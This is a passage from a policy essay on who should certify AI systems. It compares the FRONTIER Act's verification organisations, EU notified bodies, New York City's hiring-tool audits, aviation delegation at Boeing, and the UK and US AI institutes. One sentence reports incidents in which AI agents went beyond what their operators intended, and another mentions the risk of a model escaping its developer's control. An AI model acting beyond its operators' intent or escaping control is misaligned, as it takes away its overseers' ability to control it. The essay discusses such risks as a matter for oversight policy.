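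Access is one of the bill's strengths. Under section 5, a developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs. Security measures must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

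Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to reply with the corrections it has made or plans to make. The IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether the corrections are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

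This procedure would leave the developer little chance to soften a final report before the government saw it. But the bill doesn't mention drafts, so an IVO could still show one to its client and remove a passage before submitting the final report. Compliance auditors under section 4 would instead deliver their reports to the developer. That section is also contradictory, because one clause offers the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit on request, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

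If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought that an IVO report had too many redactions, the Under Secretary would review the redactions within 30 days and could read the full text. Such a review would be a useful addition to arrangements like the one between METR and Anthropic, in which readers had to trust that the redactions were justified.

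The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, check that the developer had made corrections, or follow up on an incident. These resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't set a minimum number or require a different IVO to do them.

The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing" evidence. How much this immunity would weaken an IVO's incentives depends on who else checks its work.

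### When are a model's benefits greater than its risks?

Under the bill, the IVO would find a model's risk mitigation acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition specifies which harms count but doesn't set a maximum level of risk for a model.

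Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and might cause one kind of disaster, which would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the yearly chance of the disaster at 0.5% would expect $5 billion in damage a year and pass the model, while one that puts it at 2% would expect $20 billion and fail it. The two IVOs could reach these estimates from the same test results, because no current test can measure such a probability directly.

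The standard also allows a model to carry more risk the more useful it is. If the benefits were $100 billion a year, a simple comparison of expected values would allow a 9% yearly chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. Many people would find this unacceptable. The bill doesn't specify how to compare benefits and risks, so an IVO could give disasters extra weight, but then the result would depend even more on the IVO's judgement.

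Supporters of this approach can reasonably say that society weighs benefits against risks for medicines and dams, and that ignoring benefits would be irrational. For example, a model that could help cure many diseases may justify some risk. But under this approach, nobody outside an independent verification organization (IVO) could show that it had reached the wrong answer.

### The Secretary's final authority

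An unfavourable IVO report would not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model. The developer would have to describe its corrections, and the Under Secretary's regulations could specify when corrective action was mandatory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

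The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it after making a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A developer could ask the Secretary for a hearing on a provisional order, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which would set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

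Measurements would have a limited role. If the Secretary had published methods relevant to the finding, a technical assessment using those methods would have to precede a final order. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, or to reach the conclusion the assessment supports. A provisional order could come before any assessment. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

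Some of this flexibility is sensible. If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, officials can't wait for a benchmark. The power also mostly allows more caution, because the Secretary could restrict a model even if its test results looked good.

But the Secretary could also decline to act when an IVO warns of an imminent catastrophe, and the bill requires no explanation for doing so. By contrast, it requires a written explanation for a final order, its publication with any necessary redactions, and notice to Congress within three days. Section 8 would also be the executive branch's only way to restrict a model on these grounds, so no other official could step in. A simple amendment could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing by a deadline. How much of this power, if any, a political appointee should have is part of the question of who should run certification.

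The July text would also have overridden state laws that place new outside-auditing obligations on developers, which would have threatened Illinois's audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, and it contains no binding federal safety standards.

### European notified bodies

The EU's rules on notified bodies are closer to ordinary product certification. A notified body examines whether a system conforms to the AI Act. If the system does not conform, the body must refuse a certificate and give detailed reasons. This makes it a certifier in the full sense, and sometimes it is also a tester.

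Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its top managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use assessed systems it needs for its own work. They may not do anything that could conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. The body must also have enough in-house expertise to judge work it subcontracts, and it must have liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability.

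Article 31 of the AI Act does not directly ban contingent fees. The EU's general template for product laws, a 2008 decision, bars assessors' pay from depending on the number of assessments or their results, but the AI Act omits this rule. The Act's broader ban on activities that conflict with independence probably covers such fees, though less clearly.

Providers may choose any suitable notified body, so they can look for a lenient one. Two rules make this harder. An applicant must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. A provider that is refused can still try another body, but that body should know about the refusal.

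Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data the provider used for training and testing. It can demand more evidence or more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.

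Without the power to run its own tests, a notified body would have to rely on results the provider selected, as the BBA relied on Arconic. Access to the model only as a last resort is probably enough for checking the error rate of a face-recognition system, which a tester can measure from outside. It would be a poor rule for finding hidden abilities in a general-purpose model, but notified bodies do not have that task.

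Few kinds of high-risk AI need a notified body at all:

- **Products that already need outside assessment**, such as many medical devices, go through the procedure in their own product law, with parts of Annex VII added.
- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify faces in a crowd, need a notified body if no suitable technical standard exists or the provider has not fully applied it. A provider that fully applies the standard may assess itself.
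- **Other listed uses**, including software for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, need only the provider's own assessment.

The list of biometric uses excludes software whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. It therefore excludes most of the components that FIDO certifies, even though they are among the few AI products with strict, published error limits. When police, immigration or asylum authorities use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

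The AI Act's own requirements contain few numbers. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the remaining risks must be acceptable. Providers must test against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and they usually set those thresholds themselves. A notified body could reject a threshold as too lax, but would have to use its judgement.

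European technical standards could set more definite numerical limits. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the standards are voluntary, so a provider that missed a standard's error limit could try to show by other means that its system's accuracy was appropriate. For a biometric system, the provider would have to convince a notified body of this.

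In 2026 the EU postponed these rules, partly because the standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the duties for high-risk systems would now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. Nobody yet knows how strictly notified bodies will use their powers under the AI Act. The first compulsory biometric assessments will come weeks before the first audits in Illinois.

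### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has different rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety or society. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show that they comply.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

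The second exception is understandable because there are few qualified evaluators. But the developer runs the search and judges the candidates, so it has some control over whether the exception applies. Under the code, evaluators should have relevant expertise and good information security, and be willing to protect trade secrets, but the code doesn't set detailed limits on financial ties.

The code does more to protect the test itself. Evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and resources, and a developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This restriction addresses the risk that private questions will leak to the developer during the test. The developer includes the available outside reports in its own report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

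The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers it has defined itself, largely in terms of what the model can do. It should leave a safety margin and should not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. An outside evaluator who disagrees has no veto under the code.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer that chose very lax tiers would therefore take a legal risk. But the Commission would have to argue that the tiers were unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a score had crossed a limit.

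The AI Act's computing-power threshold only helps determine which models are subject to extra requirements, so it doesn't supply such a limit. The same is true of the compute and revenue figures in Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act.

### New York City: a measurement without a pass mark

Local Law 144 has what the other laws lack, a simple measurement that the government defined. Employers in New York City may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

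impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men for interviews and 180 of 800 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Anyone with the same data should get the same ratios.

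The city's rules on independence are also reasonably strict. An auditor must not have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it must not have an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the auditor doesn't approve or reject the tool. US employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the law doesn't adopt it. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.75, or even one of 0.2, and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and a rejected applicant might use the published ratio as evidence.

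Few employers seem to have published audit reports or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer decides whether its tools qualify. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The employers' discretion also makes the published ratios hard to interpret, because an employer with a bad result has the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

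Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Its definitions of a covered tool and an independent auditor were unclear, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

City officials did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

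These studies can't show what would have happened if there had been a pass mark. More employers might have fixed their tools, or more might have claimed to be exempt. The studies show that a precise formula and an independent auditor achieve little if the company can decide whether it needs an audit, so a law with a threshold would first need to define clearly who it covers.

### Where a binding number could come from

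A developer's framework can contain firm numbers, which is the best reason to think an audit against it may leave something to override. If a company publicly promises not to release a model that scores above 20% on a named test, and then releases one that scores 24%, an auditor in Illinois could report a clear deviation. The promise works as a threshold until the company changes it. The threshold would be more useful if any change applied only to models whose testing began after the company published the change. Neither Illinois's 30-day rule nor the similar one in the FRONTIER Act requires that.

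Legislators also have a good reason not to write numbers into statutes, because a capability test can become obsolete within months and amending a law can take years. For risks that nobody can yet measure well, such as a model escaping its developer's control, a broad standard applied by experts is probably the best option available.

This argument applies less to measures with stable definitions, such as error rates for face recognition and selection ratios for hiring tools. Regulators could set limits on these now. Where tests change quickly, a law could let a regulator set the limit.

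The FRONTIER Act's licensing process could serve this purpose with little rewriting. An IVO would already have to submit its benchmarks and metrics, and would risk its licence if it materially departed from them. But as drafted, the bill would let two IVOs get licences with different metrics and no pass marks. The Under Secretary could require each plan to state a threshold and decision rule, and set common minimums so that developers had no reason to seek out the easiest plan.

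Two newer proposals would give the government a bigger role. Hashim and colleagues describe a draft SAFE AI Act that would require models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used or released them. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before release and use IVOs for assessments. Either act could produce binding thresholds if officials wrote the standards as numbers.

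A number that outsiders can't see would be less useful to buyers. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that a presidential order in June 2026 told three federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, which would include deciding who falls under it. Nobody outside government could tell whether officials had applied the benchmark consistently, though secrecy may be justified because a public test could help attackers. The same agencies were to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

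The fastest-moving commitments are also voluntary. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments include no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so the auditors could start a month before those standards exist to audit against.

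## Should certifiers be public or private?

Making certifiers public replaces commercial pressure to override a measurement with political pressure. A government certifier loses no fee when it refuses a certificate, but it answers to ministers or a president, who may want a particular system to pass or fail.

| | Public certifier | Private certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Politicians, and companies that lobby them | Clients who can take their fees elsewhere |
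| Expertise and pay | Civil-service salaries, far below those of AI companies | More freedom on pay, though developers can usually outbid it |
| Speed | Slow to hire and to buy equipment | Can grow with demand |
| Power to obtain data | A legislature can let it demand records and fine those who refuse | Whatever the contract allows, unless a law adds more |
| Secrecy | Can handle classified material, but can also classify an embarrassing result | Confidentiality clauses in its contracts |
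| Accountability | Legislature, courts and freedom-of-information requests | Lawsuits, and loss of clients or licence |
| When it errs | The error can affect every applicant | The error affects its own clients |
| Typical override | A minister wants a national company's product on sale | The certifier wants to keep a client |

Political pressure on a public certifier is harder to predict than commercial pressure on a private one. A client wants its own system to pass, but a government may also want a system to fail, perhaps because a foreign company makes it or because its owner has criticised the president. Letting a private certifier refuse to certify a system that met the thresholds is fairly safe if the scheme limits how it may do so. A public certifier with the same power would need tighter limits, such as a right of quick appeal to a court.

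If a country's only certifier uses a flawed test, it may wrongly pass systems from every developer, and nobody has a second result to compare. If one of five private certifiers uses the flawed test, perhaps a fifth of systems are affected, and disagreement with the other four may expose the flaw. People harmed by a private certifier's carelessness can often sue it, whereas US law protects federal agencies from lawsuits over most discretionary decisions.

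In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in the United States and the EU, including those for aircraft, the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. For example, government staff judge the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private parties do most of the checking of radio devices because there are too many for government staff to check and they do less harm when they fail.

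For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model or could reveal how to misuse it. Private firms under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and audit a company's governance and security. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this. Their study records who audits each industry but does not measure how well the audits work.

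### Would competition make private certifiers better?

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the most developed case for private certifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies lack the legitimacy to write their own. They propose that a government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. A regulator whose clients failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence.

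Under this plan, competition could make testing cheaper without reducing safety. If every regulator has to achieve the same accident rate, one that invents a $200,000 test as reliable as a rival's $1 million test will win clients. A government department has much less reason to look for a cheaper test.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary certification system. Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, would have the government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. It would lose that protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully, and the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

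Supporters expect such a market to raise standards. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout for legislators, predicts a "race to the top" in which verified companies gain an advantage over their competitors, and says that verifiers that lose their independence from industry will lose their licences. A race to the top is plausible if buyers can tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. If they can't, a developer gets the same advantage from either, and the lenient one is easier to earn. Drivers in New York took their cars to garages that passed them, and developers could choose lenient certifiers in the same way.

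Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would catch a lenient regulator because it judges regulators by outcomes. How well this works depends on how often the harm occurs. If an error affects 1% of one regulator's cases and 2% of another's, 10,000 cases from each would produce about 100 and 200 errors, and officials could easily see the difference.

Disasters are much rarer. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one have five clients each, and the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% for each of the strict regulator's clients and 2% for each of the lenient one's. Over ten years, a government that withdrew a regulator's licence after its first disaster would have an almost 40% chance of punishing the strict regulator and a 36% chance of leaving the lenient one alone. To do better, it would have to check the regulators' tests directly, which takes the expertise that the plan was meant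 to make unnecessary.

Another problem is that the legal protection Ball describes would make a certificate worth having even if nobody believed it, because it would block lawsuits. A certificate that only persuades buyers loses its value once they stop believing it. The threat of losing its licence would discourage a certifier from being lenient, provided that officials noticed the leniency before the harm occurred.

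Some advocates accept part of this criticism. Fathom promotes a competitive market in verification and sponsored California's SB 813, according to the committee analysis of the bill. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and that a competitive market fits voluntary schemes more naturally than compulsory ones. This is an unusual concession from a promoter of such a market. I think it is correct, because outcomes reveal least about how well a regulator is doing its job when the risks are catastrophic.

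### Boeing's 737 MAX

A public certifier can still rely on the company whose product it certifies, as happens in aviation. Stein and colleagues place aircraft safety among the regimes with the most public involvement, and in the United States only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a new airliner. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Selected Boeing employees review designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

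Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. According to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the design relied on pilots reacting to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test, and none of them told the FAA.

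During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and extended the system to work at low speeds. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the low-speed change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft.

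The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, and Boeing's delegated unit had roughly 1,500. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so hardly anyone could see the full effect of MCAS.

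Better data might not have been enough. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for instance on protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The warning was a safety measure, but it again relied on pilots reacting correctly. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

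Delegation had seemed to work well for years. US airlines had no mass-casualty crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and a manufacturer's engineers often know a component better than any official could. Delegation failed on a new function whose behaviour kept changing, and most frontier AI models also fit that description. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, forbidding them to interfere with the FAA's representatives, and giving the FAA a say in who those representatives are.

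An AI regulator that let developers' staff run its tests could also have the testing software send it every result automatically, including those from failed and abandoned runs, so that disclosure would not depend on an employee's willingness to speak up. The regulator would need enough staff to read the results.

### The government institutes in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart test frontier models but do not certify AI systems. A public certifier would probably grow out of one of these bodies or rely on its results.

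The British government set up AISI in 2023 without a statute. It is a research organisation inside a government department, so ministers control its budget and can direct its work. It tests models that developers agree to share. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, October 2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose goodwill, but AISI has no founding statute for it to break.

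AISI publishes a good deal despite this weak legal position. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The statement also listed AISI among the organisations that had reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, which suggests that AISI is at least somewhat open about its own accidents.

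De Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to the prime minister on 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). At a hearing the next day, Burnham read out passages about AI companies using AI to build their next models and promised to publish the letter that afternoon (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

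The letter was alarming, and the public could read it within a day. But Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI at the time, so the letter supported the government's policy. A finding that a government department was using an unsafe chatbot, or that a promising British company had failed a test, would show more about AISI's independence.

The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too relies on voluntary agreements, and signed the first of them with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. No statute establishes the centre, though a draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) explained.

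The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $250,000 per person for salary, equipment and overheads, that would pay for 40 people, far short of the hundreds that Stein and colleagues think necessary. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and as of November the head of the parent institute was filling in.

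The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Earlier, in September 2025, it released an evaluation that found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. That finding may well have been right, but a body that publishes only when it chooses can give readers a misleading picture even if every report is accurate.

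The US AI testing centre's chain of command is also unclear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News later reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence, both of which it needs.

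The White House has also withheld details of the voluntary testing scheme that the president ordered in June. Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that it finalised the framework in August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

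### What official statisticians can teach AI testers

Governments have long employed people to produce numbers that may embarrass them. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the figures "rigged" without offering evidence. Such revisions are routine because many employers answer the bureau's survey late. Career staff compile the figures, and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly ready for release.

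McEntarfer's dismissal did not change any published number, but it showed every later commissioner that they could be fired over an unwelcome one. It also hurt the bureau's credibility, because outsiders now have more reason to wonder whether fear influenced a favourable report, even if the staff did everything correctly. The law gave McEntarfer little protection, since it sets a four-year term "unless sooner removed".

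Argentina's government interfered in its official statistics in 2007 by replacing senior staff at the national statistics office. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) that inflation had been nearly three times the official rate. The government also fined private economists who published their own estimates. A public body that controls a measurement may therefore be able to silence the people who could correct it, which a private certifier cannot do.

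Several protections for official statistics would suit a public AI tester.

| Protection | Example from official statistics | Equivalent for AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed release dates | US agencies announce the dates of major economic figures well in advance | The score comes out a set number of days after the test, whatever it is |
| Professional control | EU law makes the heads of statistical offices solely responsible for methods and releases | Ministers cannot edit or delay a score |
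| Limits on early access | Britain's statistics office stopped showing ministers its figures in advance in 2017 | Ministers see the score when everyone else does |
| Answering to the legislature | The UK Statistics Authority reports to Parliament, not to a minister | Parliament or Congress oversees the tester's budget and leadership |
| Published methods and revisions | Statisticians explain changes to earlier figures | Readers can see whether a method changed just before an awkward result |

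Laws on professional independence do not always protect an agency's head. Greek prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou, the former chief statistician, for years over deficit figures that the EU's statistics office had accepted. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the sole head of a consumer-protection agency at will. A US agency that tests AI systems should therefore rely more on automatic publication of its results than on job security for its director, so that the public sees a score before the president can dismiss the director over it.

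A developer may ask an AI tester to keep a test score secret because it describes the company's own product. Statisticians mostly avoid this problem because figures such as the unemployment rate describe millions of people. The tester could keep the questions and transcripts private, but the law could require it to publish whether the system passed.

### Mixed designs

Most serious proposals divide the work between government and private firms. What they gain depends on which part each side gets.

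**Public testing with private certification** would let a government laboratory measure the system and a private certifier issue the certificate. NIST's test programme could supply some of the measurements. The developer could not pick a friendly tester, and private firms would not need to hold weapons-related test questions. But the laboratory could become a bottleneck, and politicians could still pressure it. The certifier could also override the laboratory's result to please its client unless the scheme forbade this. Forbidding it would leave the certifier with less to do, though it could still check that the developer sells the version the laboratory tested and watch for problems after the sale.

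The US government combines **private testing with a public decision** when it approves cloud-computing services for its own use. Under its FedRAMP programme, outside assessors examine a service and a federal agency decides whether to authorise it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something similar for the classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. At present the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The proposal would bring in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work.

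This would remove the commercial pressure and add a second expert review. It would do less about political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of that department. Unless the deciding officials could repeat some tests, they would know only what the assessors reported, as the FAA knew only what Boeing's staff passed on. They could also overrule a sound result, as happened with Elevidys. Publishing the assessors' verdict next to the official decision would at least expose an override, although classification may prevent publication for cyber tests.

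Fathom and the Great American AI Act favour **public thresholds with licensed private verifiers**. Under the June draft, CAISI would set safety outcomes and license the verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent threat would notify federal and state attorneys general, who could go to court. OpenAI's alternative would have the government set only the audit method, which Fathom criticises for leaving open how safe a model must be. Having the government set the threshold stops verifiers from competing to offer the easiest one, and involving the courts prevents any single official from blocking a model.

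The licensing body is the weak point, because a centre with $10 million and no permanent director would struggle to supervise verifiers with far larger budgets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce it, the bill would be "just words on paper". Politicians could also influence private verifiers by threatening their licences, so they might face both kinds of pressure at once. A board can make political influence harder. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission set the standards, but the governor would have appointed five of the members, and two seats were for AI businesses.

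Stein and colleagues suggest dividing the work by risk, with a public body testing for dangerous abilities and private firms handling routine measurements. This would put scarce public staff on the tests where a leak or a false pass would do the most harm. However, developers could exploit the division, for example by describing a hacking test as an ordinary coding benchmark so that a private firm runs it. The scheme would have to list which tests each body runs, and a system that fails either set should not get a certificate.

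For a face-recognition error rate or an age check, private certifiers working to a government threshold are probably good enough, because errors are frequent and other people can repeat the test cheaply. The case for a public tester is stronger when a model might help someone build a weapon, because few outsiders can check the result and a certifier's mistakes may be discovered too late. But neither AISI nor CAISI yet has the legal protection that the job would require. Until one does, a government that wanted a particular model on the market could delay a report or replace a director without having to override a published score.

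## Who checks the certifier?

A public tester answers to a legislature or a minister, and a private certifier answers to an accreditation body or a licensing agency. These supervisors mostly see paperwork, and a false certificate looks like a true one until somebody repeats the test, reads the raw data or is harmed. Most industries use several kinds of check because each one misses things that another can find.

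### What each check can find

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS follow their own international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Their assessors read a sample of a certifier's files, interview its staff and watch some of them at work. The assessors must return at least every two years. Accreditation bodies also assess each other, usually by sending a team from other countries. These checks can reveal unqualified staff, missing procedures or a manager who both runs tests and approves the results. They are much less likely to reveal a lie, because assessors mostly see what the certifier shows them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised UKAS for this weakness.

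Certifiers pay for their own accreditation, so they have a reason to prefer a lenient accreditation body. EU law removes most of that choice by allowing each country only one accreditation body and barring these bodies from competing with each other. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

Comparing laboratories is a more direct test of skill. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and gives each one a score,

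*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the agreed value and *σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score beyond 3 in either direction is unacceptable, and one between 2 and 3 is a warning. Suppose several laboratories test the same chatbot, the agreed failure rate is 5% and *σ* is 0.5 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 3.2% scores −3.6, perhaps because its grader is too lenient or its settings are wrong.

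A laboratory that does favours for clients could still score well in a comparison with other laboratories, because it knows it is being tested and has no client to please. The organiser could get round this by disguising the sample as an ordinary job. Comparisons also miss mistakes that all the laboratories make. If they all use the same language model as a grader, its errors become part of the agreed value.

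Random back-checks, like those in Gujarat, can catch a dishonest result because they don't depend on the tester's account. They suit AI well because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the tester measured, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week. Chance still limits what one back-check can prove. Suppose a tester falsely reports 12 failures in 400 trials for a system that actually fails 6% of the time. A second tester who ran another 400 trials would need at least 24 failures to contradict that report with 95% confidence, and would get that many only about half the time.

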